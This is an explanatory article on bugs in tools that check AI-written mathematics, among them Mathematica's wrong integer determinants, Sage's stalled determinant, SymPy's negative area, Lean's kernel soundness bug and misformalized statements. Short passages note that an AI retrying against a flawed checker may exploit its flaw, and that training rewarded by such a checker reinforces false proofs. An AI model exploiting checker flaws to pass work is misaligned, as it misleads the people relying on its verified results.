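# Errors in the Tools That Check AI Mathematics

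## How software checks an AI's mathematics

AI systems now write mathematics faster than people can read it, and software does a growing share of the checking. Computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica, Maple and Sage, manipulate formulas and exact numbers. Answer checkers compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, check each step of a proof written in a formal language. Like other software, all of these tools have bugs, and a bug is more likely to go unnoticed when no mathematician reads the argument.

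On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the prime numbers. He had made it with the company's model Claude, and he released it only as millions of lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain the ideas. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Their confidence rested on software, since nobody can read in a day an argument that would fill some 60,000 pages.

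Two philosophers, De Toffoli and Duede, ask in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* why anyone should accept proofs that people cannot understand. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, accepts claims that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right, though mathematicians have always made such appeals. No researcher can verify every result they need, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. When the authority is a program, outsiders can at least examine how it works.

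Some users have little besides the software to help them judge whether a proof is correct. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest of ten research-level problems in number theory that received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and 1,079,380 lines of code. A person with no higher mathematical education submitted one of the correct solutions, which was simpler than the organisers' own.

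### Who runs the tool, and when

People often run the tool on an AI's finished output. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines. He recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine ran out of memory, and that he told the company he could make no claims until he saw the code compile. The code compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

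The AI can also call the tool while it is still working. In a demonstration, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gave the coding agent Claude Code a file containing a definition and a theorem about a sum, and told it to prove the theorem. Lean reports errors and unfinished goals as the text changes, so a model can correct itself and try again. The person who receives the proof may see only the attempt that passed. If the checker has a flaw, each new attempt could trigger it.

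Developers can also use the checker's verdict as the reward in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so it needs a way to score behaviour automatically. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, observe that motivation and heuristics suit this method less well than deductive proof does, because a machine cannot measure them so easily. If the checker passes a false proof, that proof earns the same reward as a correct one, and training then makes similar false proofs more likely.

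### What each tool takes in and returns

A computer algebra system takes an expression and a command, such as solve, factor, integrate or simplify. It applies algorithms and rewriting rules and returns another expression or a number. Given the equation x² = 3, the free system SymPy returns −√3 and √3. It usually returns no proof, so the user has to trust the routine or test the result another way. Sometimes the test is easy. SymPy factors 3000000000238000000004719 into 1000000000039 × 3000000000121, and anyone can check this by multiplying the factors. It may be much less obvious how to check an integral or a simplified formula.

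An answer checker decides whether the model's final answer equals the reference answer. It may first rewrite both in a common form. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes. Some benchmarks use fixed code for this comparison, and others use a language model. Still others have a language model judge the whole solution, which is a different and harder task.

A proof assistant takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and either accepts the proof or reports an error. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. New proofs can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's library. Even so, writing formal proofs used to be very laborious. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture,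 on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years, whereas an AI system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI therefore now supplies both the mathematics and the formal text that goes into the checker.

### An answer, a numerical test and a proof

Take the identity

1/(1 + e) − 1/(1 + 1/e) = (1 − e)/(1 + e),

where e is the constant 2.718… It comes out of a worked example in Computational Discovery on Jupyter's *Symbolic Computation*, an online textbook chapter. SymPy did not recognise the two sides as equal until the user applied the command `simplify`. Then it returned the right-hand side. That is an answer.

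A numerical test computes both sides of the identity, and here each comes to about −0.4621171573. This agreement is good evidence for the identity but doesn't prove it, since two different numbers can share their first ten digits. The test is much better at disproving an identity, because a clear difference in the third digit would have disproved this one.

One proof starts by multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by e, which turns it into e/(e + 1). Both fractions then have the denominator 1 + e, so subtracting the numerators gives 1 − e. Each step applies a rule of arithmetic.

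The difference grows when a variable x replaces e. Both sides equal −1/3 at x = 2, and tests at 3 and 10 also succeed. These tests don't include x = 0, where the left side is undefined and the right side equals 1. A computer algebra system will usually simplify the left side into the right without flagging this exception. Lean's library defines 1/0 as 0 by convention, so at x = 0 the left side becomes 0 while the right side is 1. The unconditional statement is then false, and the proof fails until the author adds the condition that x is not zero.

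Sorani and colleagues arrange these checks on what they call a trust spectrum, with numerical tests at the soft end, computer algebra in the middle and proof assistants at the hard end. The ordering is sensible for the kind of evidence each tool gives, but it doesn't account for how well a particular tool is built.

### From source text to kernel

A Lean proof starts as a text file containing the statement to be proved and, typically, a list of tactics, which are instructions such as "use induction" or "simplify". The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes this file. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros expand shorthand into more basic notation. The elaborator then supplies what the author left implicit, such as which number system a "2" belongs to, and runs the tactics. It produces a proof term, which is a fully explicit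 object in a small core language.

The proof term then goes to the kernel, the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. In the core language, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel therefore works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the type the author declared. If the two agree by the rules of the theory, Lean records the theorem, and later proofs may use it.

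This division of labour makes it possible to check AI-written proofs. A tactic can be large and full of bugs, and the model that chose it can be badly wrong, but a correct kernel will still reject a bad proof term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing kernels, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. Any method can be used to search for the proof, and only the small program that checks the result has to be trusted. Lean can also export the proof term so that an independent checker, a second program with its own code, can check it again.

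The elaborator still matters because it translates the statement as well as the proof. The kernel checks the proof against the translated statement, but cannot check whether that statement matches what the author meant.

### Verdicts, right and wrong

A false acceptance occurs when a tool passes something wrong, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that pass. A false rejection occurs when a tool fails something correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items that fail. In the Ramanujan Challenge study, three language models each graded 137 written proofs that human experts had also graded. The paper reports 7.1% false positives, but this is a share of all 411 verdicts. Most of those verdicts were on proofs that the experts had marked as partial or seriously flawed, and the false acceptance rate among them is about 11.6%.

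The organisers then gave the graders summaries of each submission with lists of possible problems. False acceptances fell to about 8%, while false rejections rose from 28.4% to 35.8% of the correct proofs. The graders had become stricter across the board, without agreeing any better with the experts. (Each human grade came from a single reviewer, so the yardstick has some error of its own.)

Sometimes a tool gives no verdict. An author of the textbook chapter waited about two hours for SymPy to solve x⁴ + x − 1 = 0, gave up, and solved it by hand; a newer version of SymPy took under three seconds. Lean's tactic `decide` proves 2 + 2 ≠ 5, reports that 1 ≠ 1 is false, and fails on a proposition it cannot evaluate. Such a failure doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong, though people easily read it that way. *FaithSieve* (2026), on a system that uses Lean to check individual proof steps,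 warns specifically against treating an inconclusive result as a sign of error.

A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. A single soundness bug could in principle let the checker accept any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. De Moura (2026) describes one in Lean's kernel that allowed a proof of "False" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

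The trusted base is everything that has to be right for the verdict to be right. For a Lean proof, it includes the definitions in the statement, the logic, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the hardware. Developers can reduce how much has to be trusted in some of these parts. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents a kernel with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, but users still have to trust the compiler and runtime.

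A careless reader can enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor still shows tick marks beside a theorem that uses an earlier result with such a gap. A separate command exposes the gap by listing every assumption. The manual recommends stronger checks for proofs it calls "malicious", which include any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

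### Three different failures

The tool may compute wrongly. The textbook chapter takes a function that is positive everywhere except at x = 0, where it is zero:

f(x) = e^(−1/x) / (x²(1 + e^(−1/x))²).

SymPy gave the area under the function from −1 to 1 as (1 − e)/(1 + e), about −0.46, but the function is positive, so the area cannot be negative. Adding up 212 thin strips gives roughly 0.537, close to the true value of 2/(1 + e), about 0.538. SymPy had used the antiderivative F(x) = −1/(1 + e^(−1/x)), which drops suddenly from 0 to −1 as x passes zero. Subtracting F(−1) from F(1) counts that drop as area, so the result is exactly 1 too low. Mathematica's wrong determinants of integer matrices and the Lean kernel bug also belong here. The identity above contains the same number as SymPy's result, and a proof assistant would rightly accept that identity even though the number is wrong as the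 area.

The tool may answer a different question from the one the user meant. When asked only for an antiderivative of f, both SymPy and Maple returned F, the function with the jump. In differential algebra, the theory behind these routines, a constant is anything whose derivative is zero, so it may have one value to the left of zero and another to the right. By that standard F is correct. A user who wants areas needs a continuous antiderivative and has to know that the command does not guarantee one. Maple's command for definite integrals gave the right area. The authors think the developers who defend the discontinuous answer are mistaken about what the antiderivative command should mean.

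Someone can also mistranslate the input, so that the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal problem. This error is called misformalization. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Klowden and Tao use the same slip to show how an AI could produce a formally certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, even with the kernel working perfectly.

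Better kernels will not prevent mismatches between a formal statement and the idea behind it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that the match between the two is not itself a formal relation, so no derivation can establish it. Somebody has to read the statement. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, but they can still be long. Buzzard cites a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

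## Wrong integer determinants in Mathematica and a stalled one in Sage

Durán, Pérez and Varona, three mathematicians at Spanish universities, caught Mathematica returning wrong integers, and they describe how it happened in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013). Few users of a computer algebra system would think of checking its integer arithmetic. Integers need no rounding, and they have no jumps like the one hidden in the function that caused SymPy's negative area.

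They were studying determinants. A determinant is a number computed from the entries of a square matrix; for a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. In 1961 Karlin and Szegő proved that certain determinants, whose entries are values of a sequence of polynomials, are positive whenever the number of rows is even. Their theorem uses polynomials of consecutive degrees, such as 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the three mathematicians wanted to extend it to other sets of degrees. They had conjectures but no proofs, so they also looked for counterexamples by computing many determinants with randomly chosen parameters and checking for negative ones. They used only integers in these examples to avoid rounding errors.

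One of the three, who used Mathematica, found some counterexamples. Another checked these cases in Maple and found that they were not counterexamples. The three went through their algorithms again from scratch and concluded that one of the two systems had to be wrong. The Mathematica program then also produced counterexamples to Karlin and Szegő's theorem, which is impossible for a theorem with a correct proof. It also gave different outputs when they reran it on the same inputs.

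When a wrong determinant came out negative, it looked like a counterexample to the conjecture, so somebody checked it in Maple. Nobody had a reason to check a wrong determinant that came out positive, because it looked like one more case in favour of the conjecture, and the search could have missed a real counterexample as a result. An AI system would have the same problem if it ran thousands of cases through a computer algebra system and double-checked only the surprising ones.

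### A test that anyone could run

The original computation was too complicated to convince anyone else that Mathematica was at fault, so the mathematicians devised a simpler test. They generated a random 14×14 matrix of integers between −99 and 99 and multiplied each column by its own power of ten, from 10¹²³ for the first column to 10¹⁴¹² for the last. Then they added a second random matrix, with entries between −999 and 999, so that the huge numbers would not all end in long strings of zeros. They computed the determinant of the result twice in Mathematica, and the two answers often differed.

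For one such matrix, Mathematica returned about −3.263 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then about −8.158 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. Maple and Sage both gave about 1.951 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Mathematica's values therefore had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude. The second was 2.5 times the first, to all the digits given. A user who tried a different matrix in Mathematica 9.0.0 saw the result alternate between two wrong values, one exactly twice the other.

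Durán and colleagues found the error in every version they tried from 8, released in November 2010, to 9.0.1, on both Mac and Windows. Versions 6 and 7 seemed unaffected.

### Determinants from remainders

The usual way to compute a determinant by hand is Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one row from another until the matrix has a simple form. With exact numbers this soon produces unwieldy fractions, and the problem is much worse for a matrix with hundreds of rows. In *Lecture 12*, Kedlaya (2017) uses row reduction to turn a 4 × 5 matrix with no entry larger than 10 in absolute value into one containing −3231/1600 and 8459/6400.

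Computer algebra systems avoid this growth by working modulo a prime p, replacing every number by its remainder on division by p. The numbers stay below p, so each step is fast. Because a determinant involves only adding, subtracting and multiplying the entries, the determinant of the remainders has the same remainder as the true determinant. The program repeats the calculation for several primes and combines the results using the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders modulo different primes determine an integer up to multiples of the primes' product. Wolfram's *Some Notes on Internal Implementation* lists this method for exact determinants, but says that the notes give only a rough indication of the real code.

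For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) has determinant 3 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 13. Working modulo 11, the program computes only the remainder, 2. If it stopped there and returned the number nearest zero with that remainder, it would wrongly return 2. Modulo 5, the rows become (3, 1) and (2, 0), and the determinant is −2, which is the same as 3. The numbers with remainder 2 modulo 11 include −20, −9, 2, 13 and 24, and of these only 13 has remainder 3 modulo 5. Numbers that meet both conditions are 55 apart, so the nearest others are −42 and 68.

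The program chooses 13 over −42 and 68 by using a theorem that Hadamard proved in 1893. The absolute value of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the rows, where the length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In two dimensions the determinant is, up to sign, the area of a parallelogram with the rows as sides, and a parallelogram with given side lengths has the largest area when it is a rectangle. Here the product of the lengths is √10 × √29, or about 17.03, so the determinant lies between −17 and 17. The prime 11 alone leaves three candidates in that range (−9, 2 and 13), but 5 and 11 together leave only 13.

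*Integer matrix determinant and nonsingular rational system solving* (Storjohann, 2023) gives the general rule that the product of the primes must exceed twice the Hadamard bound, since the determinant may be positive or negative. In the example, 55 is enough because it exceeds 34.06. For the 14×14 matrix, a program would need about a thousand 32-bit primes.

Stopping too early can produce a plausible but wrong answer. Kedlaya shows this with fractions, which a program can also recover from remainders if the modulus is large enough. The fraction −3231/1600 corresponds to 236 modulo the prime 389, but the standard recovery procedure turns 236 into the simpler fraction 13/5. With a prime just above ten billion, the procedure returns −3231/1600.

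Some programs stop without relying on a proven bound. SageMath's *Fast characteristic polynomial algorithm over cyclotomic fields* describes code that tackled a related problem and stopped once three further primes had left the answer unchanged. A further prime leaves a wrong integer unchanged only if it divides the error, and a large prime rarely does. The rule should almost always work, but the developers admit that it "isn't proved".

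One wrong remainder is as bad as too few primes. If the calculation modulo 5 had given 1 instead of 3, the combined answer would have been −9, which is within the bound of 17 and looks fine. If it had given 4, the answer would have been 24, which anyone who knew the bound could reject at once.

The bound would also have exposed both of Mathematica's values as wrong. The three mathematicians printed their matrix in a later version of the paper, *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (2014), in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. The bound can use columns instead of rows, and the product of the column lengths is about 6 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁵. Even the smaller of the two wrong values is about 500 times larger than that. This test takes a few lines of code and no second algebra system, but it misses some errors, such as the −9.

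### Wolfram's reply and two repairs

The authors reported the error to Wolfram Research, the maker of Mathematica, on October 7, 2013. The company replied that there did appear to be "a serious mistake on the determinant operation" and that it had forwarded the report to its developers. By June 2014 the authors had seen no change. Version 10, released on June 29, passed their test with random 14×14 matrices, but it still gave wrong determinants for matrices from their own research, and often gave different answers for the same matrix.

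Lichtblau (2014), who worked at Wolfram, gave a personal account of the repair in a thread on the company's forum named after the *Notices* article. He traced the example in the original report to "a simple typo", which the developers corrected in version 10.0.0. The typo had hidden a deeper problem, which the company learned about from the authors in August 2014 and fixed in version 10.0.2, released after the article. The full repair took more than a year. Lichtblau doesn't describe the typo or the deeper problem, so outsiders can't tell whether the latter involved primes or bounds. He says earlier versions used a "more pedestrian" method that was generally slower but did not have this problem.

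He also says that the problem appeared only in version 9, while the authors say they saw it in version 8. Wolfram's *Fast Determinant Computation for Integer Matrices* advertised the operation as one of the new and improved algorithms of version 8, with a chart of how many times faster it was than Maple 14. A new algorithm is a likely place for a new bug, so this supports the authors' date but doesn't prove it.

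### Sage ticket 14032

Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016) responded to the *Notices* article in *Beyond the Black Box*. All three use and develop Sage, whose source code anyone can read. Sage had correctly computed the determinant from the *Notices* article. For comparison, they traced an older bug in Sage's own determinant command.

Sage 5.6 never finished computing the determinant of a certain large integer matrix. In January 2013 the problem became ticket 14032 on Sage's public bug tracker, with the priority "critical". It arose only in matrices larger than 50×50, for which Sage switched to a p-adic algorithm. The computation worked when a user chose a different algorithm.

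The p-adic algorithm finds most of the determinant by solving one system of equations, with the matrix as its coefficients and random numbers on the right-hand side. The common denominator of the solution always divides the determinant, and usually only a very small factor is missing, so the last step of the algorithm needs only a few primes. For the small matrix above, the equations 3x + y = 1 and 2x + 5y = 0 have the solution x = 5/13 and y = −2/13, so the determinant is a multiple of 13. The Hadamard bound leaves only −13, 0 and 13. The remainder modulo 3 is 1, so the determinant is 13.

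Jeroen Demeyer, then a postdoc at Ghent University, discovered that the computation stalled only for matrices of sizes 51 to 63. The fault was in the step where the routine for integer determinants called a second routine to get the determinant modulo a prime. If the prime was large, the second routine called the integer routine in turn. A recent change to another part of the matrix code had redefined "large" as anything above 2²³, or about 8.4 million. For matrices of up to 63 rows, the integer routine used primes above that limit, so the two routines called each other forever, though either would have given the right answer if the other had returned.

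Demeyer wrote a correction, and the mathematical physicist Volker Braun reviewed and approved it two days after the report. It appeared in Sage 5.7 less than a month later. The correction also added tests that every new version has to pass. In these tests, Sage computes the determinants of random integer matrices up to 80×80 and checks that det(A²) = det(A)² for a random matrix A.

The squaring test can catch errors without anyone knowing the right answer. If a routine returned determinants that were five times too large, the determinant of the squared matrix would be five times too large, but the square of the original determinant would be 25 times too large. The test would miss a routine that always returned 1, because 1 squared is 1.

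A similar relation exposed a wrong answer in Sage. Karenin (2022) asked on Sage's help site why the determinant of a product of two matrices differed from the product of their determinants (*Determinants over cyclotomic fields are broken?*). The matrix entries came from number systems that contain complex roots of 1, and the discrepancy appeared in versions 9.4, 9.5 and 9.6. A developer confirmed that the algorithm, which combines results from several primes, was failing. The proposed correction came with the comment that it "apparently fixes the problem, but I don't really know why".

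### Closed code and open code

Durán and colleagues complain that users of commercial systems cannot read the algorithms and that vendors do not publish lists of known bugs. One of the three had reported other errors to Wolfram and received similar polite replies, but the next release fixed none of them. Demeyer and colleagues also prefer code that anyone can inspect, but concede that "open source is not a panacea".

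A determinant error in open-source software supports the concession. Elbaz-Vincent (1999), in *Strange behavior of matdet*, reported that PARI, a free system for number theory, gave −2,051,114,900,000 for the determinant of a 7×7 matrix. PARI's other algorithm gave the correct answer, 1. The Hadamard bound for this matrix is about 3 × 10¹⁰, so checking the result against it would have caught this error as well. About twelve hours later, Belabas (1999) posted a correction for what he called a "(bad) typo", which in rare cases made the program skip a division by one of the numbers used in elimination.

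Other repairs were messier. In *Error in determinant (serious!)*, mabshoff (2007) traced a wrong 20×20 determinant in Sage to LinBox, an open-source library that Sage uses. A LinBox developer replaced the faulty method with ordinary Chinese remaindering the same day. mabshoff asked for a check of the new answer, 3,951,360, and William Stein got the same number from PARI. A week later another developer repaired the original method. That version worked on Intel-type processors but failed on PowerPC and Sparc machines.

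Open code also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds an error quickly. *a serious bug uncovered in Sage 9.7-10.6 (fixed in 10.7)* concerns a row-reduction routine that combines results from several primes. Version 10.7 removed the symptom by changing the default algorithm, but the developer who tracked down that change concluded that the bug was still there, "just hidden".

Comparing twelve hours and two days with Wolfram's year isn't quite fair, because Sage's developers chose their own example and Wolfram had two faults to find. Wolfram could also fix errors quickly. Hanlon (2013), in *2x2 determinant bug in math 9.0.0.0*, found that version 9.0.1 correctly handled a matrix of formulas that had caused an error in 9.0.0.

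Open code more clearly helps people who have already relied on a result. After Demeyer explained the Sage bug, users knew that it affected matrices of sizes 51 to 63 and why. Mathematica's users had only Lichtblau's statement that there had been a typo and something deeper. The three mathematicians could produce matrices that triggered the error, but they could not say which other matrices would. A researcher with old determinants from Mathematica 9 therefore had little choice but to recompute them all.

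Mathematicians might not make use of open code. In the SymPy mailing list discussion *A goof-up in symbolic math software*, started by Durchholz (2014), the SymPy developer Aaron Meurer argued that the three authors could have stepped through open code and submitted a correction themselves. Richard Fateman, a computer scientist, doubted that they knew enough about debugging, and pointed out that a vendor's experts can fix a problem promptly if the customer is important enough. His doubt matters less now that a user can ask an AI coding agent to read the source.

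### Comparing two systems

Wolfram runs millions of tests on each version of Mathematica, but they missed the determinant errors, which a colleague found using Maple. The *Notices* article therefore recommends using at least two computer algebra systems whenever an answer is hard to verify without a computer. Researchers have since applied this idea to special functions by comparing Maple and Mathematica with a reference handbook of formulas.

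A second calculation in the same system can also help. One user on Wolfram's forum, still using version 9.0.1, computed the determinant of the inverse matrix and took its reciprocal, which in exact arithmetic equals the determinant of the original matrix. This gave the correct value where the direct command had failed. Rounding the entries to ten digits before computing the determinant also gave a result that was correct in at least the leading digits. The user said he didn't know why using the inverse worked.

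Agreement between two systems does not prove that an answer is correct. Durán and colleagues report that Maple and Mathematica both gave zero for the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| with x and y each running from 0 to 1. The function is never negative and is zero only along a few lines, so the integral must be positive. Lichtblau obtained the correct value, 4/π, by telling Mathematica the range of y in advance. In the SymPy discussion, Meurer advised comparing two different algorithms, since two systems that use the same one may make the same mistake.

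### A wrong answer or no answer

Sage users whose determinant computation never finished lost time, but they could tell that something was wrong and try another algorithm or report the problem. Mathematica gave its users a wrong integer of nearly ten thousand digits with no warning. The three mathematicians noticed the error only because the number contradicted other things they could check. The difference matters more in automated calculations, where a time limit will stop an endless loop but a wrong integer goes into the next step.

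Developers sometimes have to choose between returning some wrong answers and leaving some problems unsolved. Mathematica gave the complex number 0.88 + 1.17i for the integral of √((2t)² + (4 − 3t²)²) from 0 to 2, although the function is real throughout. According to Lichtblau, the program had substituted the endpoints into an antiderivative without detecting a singularity between them, much as SymPy had done with its negative area. Wolfram's developers changed the program so that it returned this integral unevaluated. The change also stopped it from evaluating closely related integrals that it had previously got right, such as the one from 0 to 1, and when Lichtblau wrote, the company had not decided whether to release it. He did not consider the wrong integrals very serious bugs. An expert who would notice an impossible complex number might well prefer to keep the working cases, but a user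 who can't check the result is better off with the unevaluated integral.

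## Maple and Mathematica compared with a reference handbook of formulas

Formulas with variables are harder to check than a single number such as a determinant of integers, because many hold only under certain conditions and two programs can define the same function differently. In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) tested Maple and Mathematica on thousands of such formulas.

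The formulas came from an online handbook published by NIST, the US standards institute. It covers special functions, such as the gamma, Bessel and zeta functions, which come up so often in physics and engineering that they have been given names. Editors have proofread it for many years. A mismatch between the handbook and a computer algebra system may come from an error in either one, in the translation between them, or in the test.

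### From a handbook page to a test

Mathematicians typeset formulas in LaTeX, which describes how a formula looks but usually not what it means. The handbook uses LaTeX commands that each stand for one function, and it attaches many of the conditions in a form that a program can read. The team's translator, LaCASt, has patterns for translating 261 of these commands into Maple and 279 into Mathematica.

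The translator still has to guess the meaning of some notation. The notation ζ′(s, a) doesn't show whether to differentiate with respect to s or a, so the team looked up the handbook's convention for each function. Nothing marks the end of the expression after a summation sign, either. The translator includes the first term and continues up to the last term that contains the summation index. In a sum over n of c + n² + N, it takes c + n² as the summed expression and adds N once at the end.

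The team started with 9,977 formulas. They split chains such as a = b = c, and formulas with a ± sign, into separate cases, which gave 10,930. They then removed 4,307 cases that this method could not test, such as approximations and formulas containing "…", which left 6,623.

For each translated case, they first asked the system to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero. If that failed, they computed the difference at specific values: ±1/2, ±3/2, ±2 and four complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. A formula with two variables has 100 combinations of these values, though in one example its conditions left only 25. A case passed this numerical test only if the two sides agreed to within 0.001 at every combination tried.

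The two systems, Maple 2020 and the free version of Mathematica's engine, did about equally well.

| | Maple | Mathematica |
|---|---|---|
| Cases translated, out of 6,623 | 4,114 (62.1%) | 4,713 (71.2%) |
| Confirmed by simplification | 1,084 | 1,235 |
| Confirmed only at the test values | 698 | 784 |
| Confirmed either way, as a share of those translated | 43.3% | 42.8% |

Simplification alone confirmed about 26% in each system. In an earlier, smaller study from the same project, *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions* (2019), Maple confirmed a similar share, 660 of 2,405 translated equations (27.4%).

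### Why most failures were not bugs

More than half of the translated formulas went unconfirmed, which would be alarming if each one were an error in the software. For Mathematica, 1,784 cases failed at one or more test values, 655 ran out of time, and 180 stopped with an error message. Of the 1,784 failures, 687 agreed at some of the values and 1,097 at none. (These numbers come from the paper's table; the text has 691 and 1,091, which add up to two fewer.)

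LaCASt could not translate many other formulas for Mathematica. It had no pattern for a function in 1,492 cases and failed for other reasons in 418. In 130 of those 418, it could not work out what a sum, integral or similar operator applied to. In 92 the LaTeX parser failed, in 86 a prime did not mean a derivative, and in 46 LaCASt could not extract a function's arguments.

A bad translation can also pass the tests. The handbook contains the equation d²f/dx² = d/dx(df/dx), where f is a function of x. LaCASt treated f as a variable that does not depend on x, so both sides became zero and Mathematica confirmed the equation.

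Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute the 1,784 failures mainly to missing conditions and to branch cuts, which are lines where a function's value jumps. They don't count how many failures had each cause. They do give a full breakdown for a smaller check, in which they ran the numerical test on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed by simplification. The test failed for 94 of them:

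- In 79 cases, Mathematica returned "Indeterminate" or infinity, because the test had used a value at which the formula breaks down.
- Twelve cases used values that the handbook excludes, but only in the surrounding text, where the translator could not read it.
- One case was a duplicate.
- Two cases exposed a bug in Mathematica.

Only two of the 94 failures were the software's fault. The proportion may differ among the 1,784, since these 94 formulas were simple enough for Mathematica to confirm. Even so, a failed comparison is weak evidence of a bug until somebody has investigated it.

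The program that collected the conditions also caused some problems. The handbook defines the gamma function Γ(z) by an integral that requires z to have a positive real part, and the program applied this requirement to every formula containing Γ. This left no test values for a formula about |Γ(iy)| for real y, because the real part of iy is always zero.

### Errors in Mathematica, Maple and the handbook

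The most serious error in Mathematica was a crash on a handbook formula containing an integral of Laguerre polynomials. Mathematica crashed when the team set three of the formula's variables to 1.5, although the two sides agreed exactly when they entered the same value as the fraction 3/2. Wolfram's developers traced the fault to version 10.4 (March 2016) and fixed it in version 12.2 (November 2020). They also fixed an undocumented command that was supposed to list the variables in an expression but sometimes returned the expression itself.

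In Maple 2016, the command `simplify` returned 0 for the nth derivative of e^(z²) erfc(z), where erfc is a function related to the tail of the bell curve. This is wrong because the derivative for n = 0 is the function itself, which equals 1 at z = 0. Maplesoft, the maker of Maple, confirmed the defect. Maple 2020 instead returned a long sum that matched the handbook for small z but was off by more than 1 when z was above 4 or below −4. Accumulated rounding errors are the suspected cause.

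The handbook had errors too. A formula for a Legendre function had the wrong sign, both online and in the 2010 printed edition. The project found the error, and the editors corrected the online version in September 2017. Another group of formulas linked to the wrong functions from the first online release in May 2010 until the editors corrected the links in June 2020. Most of the other problems were missing or wrong annotations, which matter little to a human reader but can cause a program to misinterpret a formula.

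### Branch cuts

Every positive number has two square roots, and the symbol √ means the positive one. So √(z²) equals z when z is 3, but when z is −3 it equals √9 = 3, which is −z. A program that always replaces √(z²) with z is wrong for every negative number.

Complex numbers make this harder. Suppose z starts at 1, where its square root is 1, and moves once around zero in a circle. If the square root changes smoothly, it reaches −1 when z returns to 1. A program must give a single value for √1, so the root has to jump somewhere on the circle. The usual convention puts the jump on the negative real axis, which is called the branch cut. The square root is close to i just above the cut at −1 and close to −i just below it.

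Rules that hold for positive numbers, such as √(1/z) = 1/√z, can fail because of this jump. At z = −1, the left side is √(−1) = i, while the right side is 1/i = −i. A system that applied the rule without checking that z is positive could introduce a sign error into a long calculation.

Systems also put their branch cuts in different places. The inverse cotangent of −1/2 is about 2.03 in Maple and −1.11 in Mathematica. Neither system is wrong, because the two values differ by π and both have a cotangent of −1/2. But a formula can change value when it is copied from one system to the other. The same problem affects collections of test integrals. The reference answers in Rubi's *Integration Test Problems* hold for all real and complex values, but the computer algebra system Maxima assumes variables are real unless the user declares otherwise.

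The handbook's text explains its branch cuts carefully, but the data attached to each formula does not include this information. Although the team chose test values away from the usual trouble spots, the values often fell on the wrong side of a cut. For one formula, going once around the unit circle crosses three cuts.

### Answers that hold for most parameters

The integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), except at n = −1, where this formula divides by zero and the correct answer is ln x. A formula that holds for all but a few exceptional values of the parameter is called generic. A program that returns a generic answer without listing the exceptions can cause an error if a later step uses one of them.

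The handbook comparison ran into this with the integral of eᵗ t^(−ν) I_ν(t) from 0 to x, where I_ν is a Bessel function with parameter ν. Mathematica worked out a general expression for the difference between the integral and the handbook's formula. The difference should be zero, but the expression contains the term

2^ν √π ν / (cos(πν) Γ(3/2 − ν) Γ(1 + 2ν)).

At ν = 3/2, the cosine is zero and Γ(3/2 − ν) is infinite, so the denominator has no definite value. As ν approaches 3/2, the product of the two factors approaches −π, and the whole term approaches −1/√(2π), or about −0.398942. The other terms add up to +0.398942, so the difference is zero in the limit.

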